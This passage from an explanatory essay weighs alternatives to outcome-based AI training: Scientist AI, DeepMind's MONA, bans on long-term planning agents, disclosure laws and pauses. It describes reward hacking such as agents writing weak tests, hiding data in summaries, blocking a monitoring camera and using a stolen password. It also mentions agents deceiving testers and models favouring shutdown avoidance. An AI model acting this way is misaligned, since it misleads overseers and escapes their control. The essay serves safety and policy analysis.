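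One commercial objection to Scientist AI is that it is a predictor, and customers want agents. Bengio replies that software can turn it into an agent by asking it which action would most likely achieve the user's goal without causing harm. He also expects the model's explicit reasoning to make it more capable. But the safety argument covers only the predictor, and LawZero is still working on the agent, which is the product that would have to compete. An agent that searches for whatever action best achieves a goal might well find the stolen password, so its safety would depend heavily on the guardrail. The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the design would have the same alignment failures as agents.

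A predictor might also lack practical skill, since it wouldn't learn from rewards for its own attempts. Bengio answers that it could study records of any agent's actions and their results. Unlike a model that only copies successful attempts, it could also learn from failures what not to do. Yet the most useful records would probably come from agents that had learned from rewards, so Scientist AI, like SERA, might depend on other companies' outcome training.

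Money and time are further obstacles. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026, but one large training run might cost about $200 million. It hoped to raise hundreds of millions from governments. Bengio agrees that a competitive agent would need as much compute as the leading models, and hopes that small demonstrations will persuade companies or governments to pay for it. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast, says critics worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. LawZero could save time by retraining an existing model with the new method, but the mathematical guarantees apply only to models trained with it from the start.

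Companies could adopt the guardrail sooner, as a check on the agents they already sell. A guardrail as large as the agent would roughly double the compute bill, though Bengio thinks a smaller one would be enough because it only has to predict harm. The guardrail would make outcome training safer, but could also make it more attractive. In the game, an expected liability of 15 stops firms from training on outcomes because it lowers $G$ to −5. If a guardrail costs 3 and prevents four-fifths of the liability, leaving 3, $G$ becomes 20 − 10 − 3 − 3 = 4, and both firms train on outcomes again.

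### Rewarding each step for itself

Google DeepMind's method, MONA, keeps reinforcement learning but changes what it rewards. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary outcome training gives an early step credit for everything that follows from it. If a task has $T$ steps and step $t$ earns an immediate reward $r_t$, the two methods reinforce that step by

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t$$

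where $a_t$ is an overseer's judgment of how good the step looks at the time. The overseer may think far ahead, but the model gets no credit for what happens later. If it finds a password in step 3 and uses it to pass the tests in step 40, the success in step 40 does nothing to reinforce step 3.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three environments. In the first, a language model writes a test for a programming problem and then a program that has to pass it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward a weak test because it is easy to pass. In the second, the model summarizes a loan application without its sensitive details and then decides on the loan, so it can get more reward by hiding those details in the wording of the summary. In the third, a simple agent on a grid pushes boxes into a hole while monitored by a camera, and it can get more reward by blocking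 the camera first. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced these multi-step cheats, while MONA avoided them without requiring the overseer to recognize them as cheats.

MONA produced lower measured reward than outcome training, because cheating raises the measurement. On a task that offers no way to cheat, the loss depends on how well the overseer predicts which steps will work. Suppose an unusual first step leads to success 80 percent of the time and the obvious one 50 percent, but the overseer rates them at 30 and 50 percent. Outcome training would eventually learn the unusual step, while MONA would stick with the obvious one. A Go expert judging AlphaGo's moves this way might have kept it from becoming better than people. A company competing to have the best agent would be reluctant to accept that limit and would also have to pay for a judgment of every step.

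The reply is that judging a step is often easier than thinking of it, and that the overseer can itself be an AI. On office work, where the scoring programs are unreliable, MONA might lose very little performance. But it doesn't stop cheats that succeed within a single step. And if developers train the overseer on which steps led to success, later results indirectly affect the reward again. The three environments are also much simpler than the jobs that companies sell agents for, so it is unknown how much performance MONA would lose at commercial scale.

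Even an imperfect substitute for outcome training could make liability more effective. Suppose MONA moves 15 points of the market at a cost of 12, while outcome training moves 20 points at a cost of 10, and that MONA creates no extra liability. A firm gains 3 from MONA and $10 - \ell$ from outcome training, so it gives up outcome training once the expected liability $\ell$ exceeds 7, compared with 10 if MONA were unavailable.

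### Banning a kind of agent

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed a much blunter way to weaken the incentive. The five researchers, who include Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them, because such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and tests are unlikely to reveal this incentive. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), a test could fail because an agent recognizes it or behaves well until a date after its release.

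A ban on long-term planners would still allow much outcome training. A model that practices mathematics problems for a few minutes each would probably be legal, but one that practices assignments lasting weeks might not be, and those longer tasks are the most likely to teach instrumental drives. Because the proposal targets a kind of system, it could also cover a student model that learned long-term planning by copying a reward-trained teacher. Deciding what counts as "long-term" and "sufficiently capable" is hard, and if the researchers are right about tests, a regulator can't rely on testing to decide.

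The proposal has influenced research more than law. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* builds on it but would base the rules on how autonomous an agent is. An agent trained by imitation can be just as autonomous as one trained on rewards, so such rules would discourage autonomy without favoring either training method.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a broader ban, which has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The proposal would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Penalties would be comparable to those for illegally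 developing nuclear weapons, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

Almost all of this is about what a system can do, however it learned to do it. A version of Scientist AI that equaled human experts in most fields would apparently be illegal too, even if it had never been trained with rewards. The bill comes closest to addressing outcome training in its list of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. If rewards made that ability more common, developers would have a strong reason to avoid them. But models trained only to imitate text also gave answers that favored avoiding shutdown in some written tests, so developers couldn't rely on imitation to keep their systems legal. The new agency could write rules about training methods, though nothing in the summary requires it to.

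### What the disclosure laws cover

California and New York have passed disclosure laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). At October's rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than seven minutes. Neither law requires a developer to disclose how much of a model's training used rewards, or what the training rewarded.

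SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning. If Sam McCandlish's statement is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less and would not count as frontier models. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it has trained even one larger model. A compute threshold might even favor outcome training slightly, because developers that use outcome training need less pretraining and can more easily stay under the threshold.

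Incident reports could have a larger effect by making it easier to hold a developer liable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed a safety law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but both doubt that liability alone is enough. Only the difference in liability between training methods affects which one a developer chooses. If imitators caused just as much harm, $\ell$ would be zero however much courts awarded. California's suit against OpenAI may show how much agents' misbehavior can cost a developer, but it won't show whether imitation would have cost less.

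### Slowing down alone

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal rules: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and powers to slow frontier development. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted it.

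The delay applies to the imitation stage. Anthropic could keep training its existing models on rewards in the meantime, so the delay doesn't make outcome training less attractive. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in was more relevant, but OpenAI meant it to be temporary.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how far Anthropic's measures would push back more capable AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these medians:

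| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months until the same point |

The first estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and the estimate assumes that the company keeps it as AI research speeds up. Amodei recommends making the longer wait a legal requirement. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Even then, a general slowdown would give researchers more time to build alternatives,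 but it would not give companies a reason to buy them.

Amodei also believes that one company's good practices spread through the market, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In principle, this could weaken the incentive for risky outcome training if enough talented researchers refused to work on it. The evidence is mostly Amodei's own experience, and he gives no example involving the choice of training method. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead also pulls its rivals into a faster race toward superintelligence.

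Companies could escape the two-firm trap by agreeing not to train on outcomes. But antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to raise their profits by holding back a better product. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

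The suit is about slowing AI in general, and the companies may well win it. Still, the threat of such suits makes a private agreement on training methods less likely. A law that required every company to hold back would avoid this problem, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement.
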